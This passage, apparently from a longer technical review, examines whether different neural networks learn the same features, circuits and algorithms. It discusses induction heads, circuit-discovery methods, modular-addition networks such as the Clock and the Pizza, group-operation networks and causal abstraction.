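Here *w*ᵢ₁ measures how strongly photograph *i* belongs to dimension 1, and no value can be negative. If two photographs of dogs both have a value of 0.8 on a dimension for animals, that dimension adds 0.64 to their similarity. Each dimension is a list of values, one per photograph, so researchers can compare dimensions across models without aligning the models' neurons. A dimension describes how the whole layer groups photographs, and it need not correspond to a single direction in the activation space.

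To score a dimension, the researchers paired it one-to-one with a dimension in each of the other 161 models, squared the cosine between their two lists of values and averaged the results. Lists without negative values always overlap somewhat, so they corrected the scores using shuffled photographs. The 8,100 dimensions scored from 0.0003 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on the same model typically gave 0.84, so even the most universal dimension reached only 64% of the practical ceiling. Because the scores are averages, 0.54 could mean a near-perfect match in about half of the models or a moderate match in all of them.

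Dimensions derived from random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks scored near zero, so the agreement does not come simply from photographs that already look alike or from the design of the networks. Replacing the photographs with pictures of objects in cluttered scenes left the ranking of models largely unchanged (a correlation of 0.81), so the agreement also depends little on the choice of photographs.

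This is good evidence that such varied models share some features, but also evidence against strong universality among them. Nearly all the models recognise objects or do related tasks, yet no dimension comes close to recurring perfectly. A dimension could also score low because the method recovers it poorly, even if every model has it. The typical ceiling of 0.84 makes this unlikely to explain low scores in general, but poor recovery could still explain the lowest ones.

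### Universal dimensions are easier to interpret

Mahner and colleagues also showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual appearance, both or neither. Raters answered "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. They saw a shared concept, such as animals or food, in 80% of the most universal dimensions. The share of dimensions with only a visual resemblance, such as colour or texture, was about the same at every level of universality.

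An analysis using the photographs' categories instead of raters' judgments supports the same conclusion. In the most universal tenth of dimensions, about 78% of the variation was between categories, so photographs of the same kind of object tended to have similar values. In the least universal tenth, about 29% was between categories.

This does not necessarily contradict the older view that early, simple features such as edge detectors are the most universal, because the main analysis covered only a late layer, where most models have to separate objects. At three earlier depths, universal dimensions were again easier to interpret, but fewer of them were about concepts.

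Because universality and interpretability are linked, studying only recognisable features, as the early work on curve detectors did, can make networks seem more alike than they are.

Model-specific dimensions contribute about as much as universal ones to how a model arranges photographs. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity table. The loss was almost unrelated to the dimension's universality, with a correlation of 0.01 over all dimensions and a typical correlation of 0.08 within a model.

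This is a problem for the version of strong universality that Bereska and Gavves propose, in which only the core features must recur. If "core" means important to the similarity table, the core features are no more likely to recur than the others. Another test of importance, such as the effect on accuracy, might lead to a different result. The GPT-2 study found that stable features mattered more than unstable ones, using predictions as well as reconstruction to measure importance. But it compared SAEs of a single network, and a feature that every SAE finds in GPT-2 may still be absent from other models.

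### Which models count

No single property of the models explained the scores. A model's average universality had almost no correlation with its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or its number of weights (0.08). Among 64 models trained on ImageNet, differences between architectures were not statistically significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

Narrow training did seem to lower scores. Twenty-five networks had the same design and training photographs but learned different tasks, from removing noise to classifying objects. The average scores for groups of similar tasks ranged from 0.05 to 0.12, well below the median of 0.22 for all models. Networks that learned to classify objects or scenes scored highest in this group. In a separate comparison of four networks that differed only in training data, one trained only on faces scored 0.056, while those trained on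 varied objects scored slightly above 0.10.

These scores depend on which models are compared, because a dimension counts as universal if it recurs in the other models in the set. Most of these models learned from varied photographs of things that people care about, and the test photographs showed everyday objects. Even if all face networks shared certain features, those features would look model-specific, because the set included few face networks and the test included few photographs that would activate those features.

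## Do they build the same circuits?

Networks can have identical features and still connect them differently, as the two constructed cat-and-dog networks do. Comparing circuits therefore requires comparing connections as well as components, and checking that interfering with corresponding parts has corresponding effects.

Researchers usually represent a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, the groups of ordinary neurons between the attention layers. Each node reads from the model's main channel and adds its output back, so it can affect any later node. The graph has an edge for each of these connections, and even Pythia-160M, a small model, has 11,467 of them. A circuit is a small part of this graph that accounts for most of the model's performance on one task.

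Researchers usually find circuits by activation patching. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a good model predicts "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", it predicts "John". Researchers run the model on both sentences, then run it on the original again with one component's activation copied from the altered sentence. If the prediction shifts towards "John", that component matters. A circuit is faithful if the model still predicts "Mary" when all activations outside the circuit are copied from the altered sentence.

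### How an induction head works

The best-known recurring circuit in language models continues a repeated pattern. In the text "A B … A", it raises the probability of B. Suppose a text reads "Ada Lovelace wrote the notes. Later, Ada". The circuit uses two attention heads in different layers:

1. At "Lovelace", a previous-token head attends to the word before and adds the information that this word was "Ada".
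2. At the second "Ada", the induction head compares a query from that position with a key from each earlier position. The key at "Lovelace" matches, because it now contains information about the preceding word.
3. The induction head copies "Lovelace" to the current position, which raises its probability as the next word.

The rule works for any pair of words, so it also works on random sequences the model has never seen. It needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. Olsson and colleagues found that their one-layer model never formed induction heads, while all the deeper ones did. They then changed the design so that each key could combine the current word with the previous one, giving a single layer the information that the first head normally supplies. With this change, a one-layer model showed the sharp improvement in using earlier text that normally accompanies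 induction heads, and a two-layer model showed it sooner than usual.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models that varied widely in size, with one to 40 layers and up to 13 billion weights. These are not 34 independent trials, because they trained each model once and used the same texts in the same order for all the models trained on a given dataset. However, a second set of small models, trained only on books, shows that the result doesn't depend on one collection of text.

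They also saw evidence of a different circuit in GPT-2. Suppose the words in the example are numbered, so that the first "Ada" is word 1, "Lovelace" is word 2 and the second "Ada" is word 7. At word 7, the earlier head attends to the previous "Ada" and copies its position, 1. The later head adds one to this position and attends to word 2. Both circuits end by copying "Lovelace", but this one passes a position between the heads instead of information about which word came before. The 34 models could not use this circuit, because their design does not add positions to the main channel. The test on repeated random words that Olsson and colleagues used for large models cannot distinguish the two circuits.

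Mamba, a language-model design without attention heads, needs different parts. It carries information forward in a state, a fixed-size summary that it updates at every word. *Towards Universality* (2024) used patching to trace how a 24-layer Mamba model continues repeated patterns. A short convolution, which blends a few neighbouring words, combines "Ada" and "Lovelace" and writes them into the state of layer 17. When "Ada" appears again, the model retrieves "Lovelace" from that state. The convolution writes them one word after "Lovelace", and the paper has no explanation for the delay.

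Comparing features would have revealed little of this difference. The paper matched sparse autoencoder features from a 12-layer Pythia model with features from Mamba. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, compared with 0.76 for two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

### Over training and scale

Circuits can also change within a single training run. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights through 300 billion tokens of training. Its most detailed analysis concerned the task with John and Mary. At the end of training, the circuit in Pythia-160M had three steps. Induction heads responded to the repeated name. Their output fed S-inhibition heads, which steered later attention away from that name. Name-mover heads then attended to the other name and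 copied it, while copy-suppression heads lowered the probability of the repeated one.

Individual heads did not keep these roles throughout training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion, though the model still performed well. To check whether the steps survived such changes, Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of knocking out the heads responsible for a step, as a share of the effect of knocking out everything that could influence the next step. If knocking out those heads lowers the score by 3 points and knocking out everything lowers it by 4, the share is 75%. The shares were generally above 50% throughout training in all the models with at least 160 million weights. For the final step, they were above 70%.

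That is good evidence that the same three steps recur, but with a share of 50%, other routes could also contribute substantially, and these could differ between models. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads in the first step, which Pythia-160M did not. Copy-suppression heads improved performance in Pythia but worsened it in the circuit researchers originally described for this task.

The timing was also regular, with most Pythia models forming induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* found that previous-token heads in Pythia-14M also emerged at roughly similar points in training across seeds. On the two-head account, previous-token heads should form no later than induction heads, because an induction head has nothing to match against until a previous-token head exists.

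All Pythia models share a design and a training dataset, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be specific to this family. They also chose tasks that small models can do, and harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

### Between model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested whether circuits recur across model families by studying how models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights compare two numbers. Models in the Qwen family had a highly consistent circuit, in which a few attention heads write a signal needed for the task. In models from other families, the relevant information emerged much earlier and was spread over many components. All these models perform well on such tasks, so you can't tell from their performance which circuit they use.

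Models from one developer tend to have similar designs, data and training methods, and any of these could explain the consistency within Qwen. Whatever the cause, the result limits what Tigges and colleagues' findings can support, because a circuit can recur at every size in one family and still be absent from another.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a similar split between architectures in models with about a billion weights, on tasks that combine simpler ones. If the split persists in much larger models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Mistral Large, and researchers would have to analyse each model separately. The paper suggests looking for regularities within a class of models instead. Its example is mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Based on one such model, OLMoE, it hypothesises that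 models of this kind and size may all build their circuits on previous-token heads.

### Shared circuits in two vision models

The most favourable evidence comes from vision. In *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (ICML 2026), Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues studied how much computation two large vision models share when both recognise a rabbit. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Its features read from one layer and help reconstruct the outputs of later layers, so it can represent a computation that runs through the network. They trained one transcoder on both models at once, then pruned it separately for each model and object class, keeping only the features that the model needed.

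The features that survived pruning in both models, typically a few hundred, were alone enough to preserve 89% to 98% of the full circuit's accuracy in each. Hundreds of other features were present in both models but survived in only one model's circuit. This is direct evidence that networks can share features but use them differently. For example, one model's rabbit circuit might rely heavily on ears, while the other model has an ear feature but recognises rabbits mainly by their fur.

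Thasarathan and colleagues also moved a class from one model to another without further training the second model. This is a demanding test because the transferred class has to work with the second model's features.

The comparison goes deeper than the early work on curve detectors, which followed connections back through one layer. But training a single dictionary to describe two models with few active features favors features that serve both. Applying the method to two models known to work differently would show how much sharing the method itself produces. The percentages compare the shared features with the full circuit rather than the original model, so they don't account for what the full circuit missed.

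### One model, many circuits

A difference between two models' circuits is only informative if repeated searches in one model find the same circuit. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on the task induction heads perform. Each input had five words, then a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and the model had to produce the target. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, or from a natural mixture. Using three samples for each of these five conditions, they extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Their algorithm tested connections one at a time and removed those whose removal hardly changed the output.

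The circuits differed between word-frequency bands, but the differences had almost no effect on what the circuits did. In all but the smallest model, circuits for rarer words were larger, and circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion weights, Makou and colleagues started from the edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges found for only one band. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the others. In every model except the smallest, edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

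Even three searches on the same band, each with a fresh sample of words, gave different results. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about as well on the other samples as on its own. This is probably because the model has several interchangeable routes. An algorithm that removes one connection at a time has to keep some route, and small differences in the inputs determine which. However, all 25 heads in this model with the attention pattern typical of an induction head belonged to the part that every condition shared.

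In the largest model, however, circuits found with rarer words scored 92% on common words, but circuits found with common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

They also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small networks to copy from the text after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another, and confirmed in six of them that the two jobs relied on different components. In these networks the circuits overlapped little, and adding the edges specific to one job didn't help with the other.

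Other tasks do seem to involve several mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks, for example by adding a third person to the sentence about John and Mary. They extracted a circuit for each variant in three models and tested it on the others, using the score

faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (whole model − baseline),

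where each term is the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and the baseline is the preference when every component carries altered activations. If the whole model scores 4, the baseline −4 and the circuit 2.4, faithfulness is 6.4/8, or 0.8.

Only 43 of 136 pairs of variants had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in seven, neither did. All nine pairs for induction, the task of continuing a repeated sequence, worked both ways, which agrees with Makou and colleagues' result on a similar task. The induction circuit may therefore be unusually stable, and findings about it may not apply to circuits in general.

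A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also combine separate mechanisms for different kinds of example. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A single circuit extracted from both kinds of example scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Someone who saw only those last two scores might have concluded that the model handles both tasks in the same way. For the same reason, two models could appear to have different circuits for one task only because the circuits were extracted from different mixtures of cases.

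### The choice of method

Methods for finding circuits also disagree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied two popular methods to six tasks in five models. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either. Two circuits of ten components that share five score 5/15, or 0.33. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of 0.23, lower than the 0.56 average for circuits that one method found for two different tasks. A researcher who used one method on GPT-2 and the other on Pythia could easily mistake a difference between the methods for a difference between the models.

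Conversely, the high overlap between tasks may make two models appear to share a circuit for every task, if both rely on general-purpose components. Removing the circuit for one task reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did, or 5.4 points more with the second method. The circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks that many tasks need. Similarly, *Beyond Patching* (2026) identified a set of components in GPT-2 that mattered for all twelve of its tasks.

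Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks but varied between examples of the same task. With the first method, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 3.9% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 88.6% for circuits made of whole components.

| Two circuits from the same model | Overlap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.23 | Li and Subramani |
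| Different tasks, same method | 0.56 | Li and Subramani |
| Variants whose circuits work in both directions | 0.54 | Rai and colleagues |
| Variants whose circuits work in neither direction | 0.45 | Rai and colleagues |
| Same word frequency, fresh sample (1.4 billion weights) | 0.39 | Makou and colleagues |
| Different word frequencies (1.4 billion weights) | 0.37 | Makou and colleagues |
| Two jobs known to use different components | 0.21 | Makou and colleagues |

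The first two rows count components and the others count edges, so only rows from the same source are comparable. Still, circuits that do the same job can overlap by 0.23 or 0.54, and circuits that fail on each other's inputs can overlap by 0.45, so overlap alone is a poor measure of whether two circuits work the same way.

### How many circuits explain one behaviour?

Better search methods would not remove all the disagreement, because several circuits may explain a behaviour equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

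Each circuit also allowed many interpretations. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Méloux and colleagues listed every way of reading a circuit's neurons as logic gates that was consistent with their activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two proposed algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms passed the standard causal test perfectly, in a combined total of 159 places.

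As the network's hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that learned several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates. Large models learn far more than four tasks, so they may have fewer rival interpretations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which makes it easy for many circuits to pass. But Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion weights.

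Méloux and colleagues point out that a unique explanation may not be necessary for predicting or controlling a network. Uniqueness matters more for universality. Suppose a researcher takes two identical copies of the XOR network and extracts one of the 85 circuits at random from each. The two circuits would match with probability 1/85, or about 1.2%, so the copies would almost always look different. A researcher who searched all 7,225 pairs for a match would be certain to find one, and might also find one between networks that differ in other respects.

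### What would count as a shared circuit?

Given these results, comparing one extracted circuit from each model can't establish that the models share a circuit or that they don't. A convincing comparison would have four parts:

1. Extract several circuits from each model, using the same method and fresh samples of the same kinds of input, and keep the connections that recur.
2. Compare the agreement between models with the agreement between repeated searches in one model, which is the practical ceiling, and with the agreement between circuits for unrelated tasks, which is the baseline.
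3. Match components by what they read and what they pass on, since their positions may differ.
4. Intervene on the matched connections, choosing an intervention that would have a different effect if one model used another circuit.

The two induction circuits show how the last step could work. In the two-head circuit found in most transformers, the earlier head writes its information at "Lovelace". In the second GPT-2 circuit, it writes at the final "Ada". Erasing what earlier heads have written at "Lovelace" should therefore disable the first circuit but not the second, even though both give the same answers on ordinary text.

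The intervention also has to remove the connections outside the circuit. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, including those the search rejected, so the circuit may succeed because of connections that are not part of it. Makou and colleagues found that, in their largest model, keeping these connections raised the accuracy of the edges shared by all conditions by 85 percentage points.

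By these standards, the two-head induction circuit is the best candidate for a shared circuit in language models. Olsson and colleagues could read its connections directly from the weights of small models that have only attention layers. Makou and colleagues add evidence from Pythia models, which also have MLP blocks. In these models, heads with the typical induction pattern connect more strongly to previous-token heads in earlier layers than other heads in the same layers do. For number comparison, the evidence so far suggests that circuits are shared within a model family but differ between families.

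## Do they carry out the same algorithm?

Two language models that use different circuits to compare numbers might still follow the same steps at a sufficiently abstract level. This is hard to check because nobody can yet work out a large model's whole procedure. Small networks trained on exact arithmetic are a better test because the task has a complete mathematical description and researchers can run the network on every possible input.

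### Addition as rotation

The most studied task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the sum 3 + 5 wraps around to 1. One way to compute this is to treat each number a as a turn of a/7 of a circle, so that adding two numbers means making one turn after the other. A candidate answer c is correct if turning back by c/7 of a circle then leads to the starting point.

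The steps around the circle can also be larger. At frequency k, the number a becomes a turn of k × a sevenths. The score for candidate c, called its logit, is

logit = 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n),

which reaches its maximum of 2 when c is correct. For a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.45 |
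| k = 2 | −0.45 | 2 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.80 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 4 | 0.80 | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −2.25 |

The right answer, 1, scores highest at both frequencies, but the runner-up is different at each. Adding the scores therefore widens the right answer's lead from 0.75 to 3.20. Real networks usually combine several frequencies.

Suppose one network uses only k = 1 and another only k = 2. Their features for the number a are the cosine and sine of 2πka/7. Over the seven possible inputs, every feature of the first network has exactly zero correlation with every feature of the second. Centered kernel alignment, which compares whole layers, would also give a score of 0 for the layer that represents a. Yet both networks use the same algorithm, which turns numbers into rotations, combines the rotations and checks each candidate by turning back.

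### One procedure for many groups

Chughtai and colleagues showed that this procedure is a special case of one that works for any finite group. A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the rearrangements of five objects. A representation assigns each operation a matrix, a square table of numbers that describes a transformation of space. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation.

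For example, if three objects sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each of their six rearrangements is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2-by-2 matrix describes. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones acting on separate directions. The seven basic features of the five-object task are its irreducible representations. The simplest useful one, the sign, is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. Another, the standard representation, places the five objects equally far from one another in four-dimensional space and uses 4-by-4 matrices.

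The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices for the inputs a and b.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for the combined operation ab.
3. For each candidate c, multiply by the matrix that undoes c and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum, called the trace, is largest when undoing c exactly cancels ab, which means that c is the correct answer.

For a rotation by angle θ, the trace is 2cos θ, which gives the formula for modular addition. For the standard representation, the trace is one less than the number of objects that return to their starting positions. The correct answer therefore scores 4, and a candidate that differs from it by one swap scores 2.

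In the five-object network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the output scores with only those traces reduced the network's loss, a penalty for wrong or uncertain answers, by 70%. Removing the standard matrix for ab from the neurons' activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than the 4.8 from guessing.

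They then trained networks on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each. The groups included modular addition with 113 and 118 numbers, the symmetries of polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and rearrangements of five and six objects. In every case, the representations the networks used accounted for at least 93% of the variation in their input and output weights on average.

The algorithm fit addition less exactly than it fit rearrangements. When the researchers kept only the terms that the algorithm needs, the average loss fell for rearrangements but rose for addition. In transformers that added with 118 numbers, it rose from less than a millionth to 0.26. A loss of 0.26 is still far better than guessing, but the increase means these networks use something the algorithm leaves out.

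Networks varied in which representations they used. Across 50 seeds of the five-object task, they most often used two, typically the sign and the standard, but some used more. None used the six-dimensional one. Transformers used fewer representations than simpler networks, although they had more weights. Because of this variation, Chughtai and colleagues accepted weak universality and rejected the strong version.

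Multiplying the standard matrices by the sign gives another four-dimensional representation. It performs better for the same total size of weights, but networks learned it less often, which puzzled the researchers. Their account also did not explain in detail how a layer of simple neurons multiplies matrices in step 2.

### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, looked at this multiplication step in networks that added with 59 numbers. They called the rotation procedure the Clock. It has to multiply features of a by features of b, because

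cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

Attention can do this, since it multiplies activations by weights that themselves depend on the input. Ordinary neurons only add their inputs and then apply a simple function. Networks without working attention might therefore find another method, and Zhong and colleagues found one, which they called the Pizza:

1. Place a and b on a circle, as in the Clock.
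2. Take the midpoint between them. Its direction from the centre is half the combined angle, or exactly opposite to that.
3. Double the angle, which removes the ambiguity. Neurons can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Compare the result with each candidate c.

On the same scale as before, the score is approximately

logit ≈ 2|cos(πk(a − b)/n)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

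The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the seven-hour clock, 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1. At k = 1, the Clock gives the correct answer a score of 2 for each sum, while the Pizza gives it 2, 1.25 and 0.45. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the centre, where the slices of the pizza are too thin to tell apart. Another frequency can make up for this, as at k = 2, where the Pizza's score for 2 + 6 is 1.80.

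Because of this difference, the two procedures can be told apart even when both always give the right answer. Zhong and colleagues trained one network with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed at a constant value. In the second network, the correct answer's score depended strongly on a − b. When they kept only one circle of that network's input features, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

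As the researchers let more of the attention change with the input, networks switched rather sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed more of this input-dependent attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to use the Clock for some frequencies and the Pizza for others. The training data and task stayed the same, so an apparently minor choice of architecture was enough to change the algorithm.

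Clock and Pizza describe only a minority of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. This result is less famous but a bigger problem for universality. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the paper's test for arranging numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the paper doesn't explain their procedures. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have come close to a circle.

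### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) raised the next challenge in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, which studied rearrangements of five and six objects using the same setup as Chughtai and colleagues. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except in the trivial case of the sign, where the matrices are single numbers. They proposed that the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger one. For example, of the 120 rearrangements of five objects, the 24 that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset.

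A neuron can detect whether the combined rearrangement belongs to this coset without multiplying anything. Suppose b acts first and moves object 1 to some place. Then a moves whatever is in one particular place to place 5, so object 1 ends up there only if the two places are the same. Each place has a different number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4). The neuron receives the number for the place a moves from, and the negative of the number for the place b moves object 1 to. The sum is zero exactly when the places match.

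If the sum is positive, the neuron is active, and its output weights favour candidates that do not move object 1 to place 5. A second neuron with the signs reversed is active when the sum is negative. Twenty-five such checks, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five objects.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on permutations of five objects and 100 on permutations of six. The activations of more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some smaller group than overall, and most were almost constant within those cosets. In the five-object networks, removing the neurons that did not show this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128.

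They also tested definite predictions of the coset account by changing the networks. Reversing the signs of the inputs from both a and b should do no harm, because matching values still cancel, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should make the network fail, and accuracy fell to 0%. The most surprising prediction was that replacing each neuron's activation function with the absolute value should help, since one neuron could then replace two. The average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

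Chughtai and colleagues' evidence from the output scores could not have distinguished the two accounts. A network that scores each candidate by how many cosets of this kind it shares with ab is counting the objects that the candidate and ab send to the same place. The trace of the standard representation is that count minus one. Subtracting one from every score doesn't change the prediction, so the two procedures have the same outputs.

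### How the accounts fit together

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue that both earlier teams had described the neurons correctly but neither had explained how they work together. The standard representation has five evenly spaced points, and the matrix for a moves each point onto one of the five. A neuron's input from a is the position of one moved point along a fixed line. This position is a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, as Chughtai and colleagues found. It also has only five possible values, one for each place the point can land, so it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues found.

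A complete circuit of this kind needs one neuron for every pair of points, so five points require 5² = 25 neurons. The signed version of the standard representation needs at least ten points, because the sign can flip each point to the opposite side, so its circuit requires at least 100 neurons. That would have filled most of the hidden layer in Chughtai and colleagues' main network, which had 128 neurons. This explains why networks prefer some representations, since how often they learn each one depends on the size of its smallest set of points rather than its number of dimensions. The choice is still random for any one network, but the odds of learning a representation depend on how many neurons its circuit needs.

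Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on all 14,400 input pairs. The program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network could deviate from it. If the explanation is wrong or incomplete, the possible deviation is too large for the program to guarantee a useful minimum.

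Of 100 five-object networks, 45 received a guarantee of at least 95%, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. About half received a guarantee of 0%. Wu and colleagues found that many of these departed from the account, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though the researchers admit they may have made it more conservative than necessary.

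So the answer for these networks depends on whether one compares neurons or circuits. All of them had neurons of the kind that both earlier papers described, but only about half combined them into the circuit that Wu and colleagues understand. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be right, and the results were qualitatively similar. An intervention that has the predicted effect is therefore weaker support for an algorithm than it seems, since a network that works in another way may respond similarly.

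### The unifying accounts of 2025

McCracken and colleagues tried to bring addition and rearrangement under one description. They started from the Chinese remainder theorem, by which one can identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder places the number in a coset, and only one number in that range belongs to both.

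This works for 91 because 91 = 7 × 13, but 59 is prime and has no such cosets. McCracken and colleagues instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at some frequency. In the seven-hour example, the scores at k = 1 are positive for 0, 1 and 2, and those at k = 2 are positive for 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both sets. On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways to build such sets, and adding up the scores finds their intersection.

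The account also predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues proved that m randomly chosen frequencies are enough if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where ρ is the required probability of success and δ is the required lead over every wrong answer, as a share of the correct answer's score. With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, a clock with 59 numbers needs five frequencies, and one with 5,900 numbers needs only nine. In the trained networks, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

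Networks with one hidden layer and no learned input features are an exception. They still combine sine waves, but they use every available frequency (29 for n = 59) instead of following the version of the algorithm that uses only a few. Adding another layer or learned input features reduces the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* compares the shape of the hidden activations. If each neuron's input is the sum of a sine wave in *a* and a sine wave in *b*, then neurons with the same frequency can differ only in where the two waves peak. If the two peaks coincide in every neuron, the points for all pairs (*a*, *b*) form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the peaks are independent, the points form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

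The paper found a disc in networks with constant attention and in those with ordinary attention, including two that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. Across hundreds of training runs, the two types of network were almost indistinguishable by this measure. The paper concludes that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

This only partly undermines the earlier result, because Zhong and colleagues mainly measured the output scores and how they respond to changes in the inputs, while the later paper measured what goes into the neurons. Two networks could have the same disc in the hidden layer and process it differently afterwards. But the original description of the Clock, in which the angles are already combined before they reach the neurons, looks wrong.

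The paper also makes the broader claim that all its networks use the torus or a linear projection of it, including a fourth design that kept a and b separate and formed a torus. This claim is too permissive, because one projection of the torus keeps the circle for a and discards b, and no network could add the two numbers from that. The finding that networks with both kinds of attention form the disc is narrower and much more informative.

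### When any network can run any algorithm

In each round of this dispute, researchers compared networks at a different level of description. At the most detailed level, no two networks match. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that any circuit counts as an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. More abstract descriptions can fit many networks, so researchers need a way to test whether a description applies to a given network.

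Causal abstraction is the usual formal test of whether a network runs an algorithm. The researcher proposes a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate variables, such as the combined angle in the Clock, and tests it by activation patching. This means replacing only the part of the activations that stands for one variable with the same part from a run on another input. If the map is correct, the network's output should change exactly as the algorithm's output would if that variable changed in the same way.

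The strictest definition in *Parasite Features* (2026) requires an actual set of neurons to play the role of the variable for every pair of inputs. That is too strict if networks spread information over many neurons. Looser definitions let the researcher transform the activations first, but the result then depends on which transformations are allowed.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with no restriction on the transformation, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The theorem has other conditions, which they consider realistic. The most important is that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the input can be recovered from the activations. A sufficiently flexible transformation can work out the input, compute whatever variable the algorithm needs, and choose new activations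 that lead to the required output. The network then counts as implementing the algorithm, even though the transformation does the computation.

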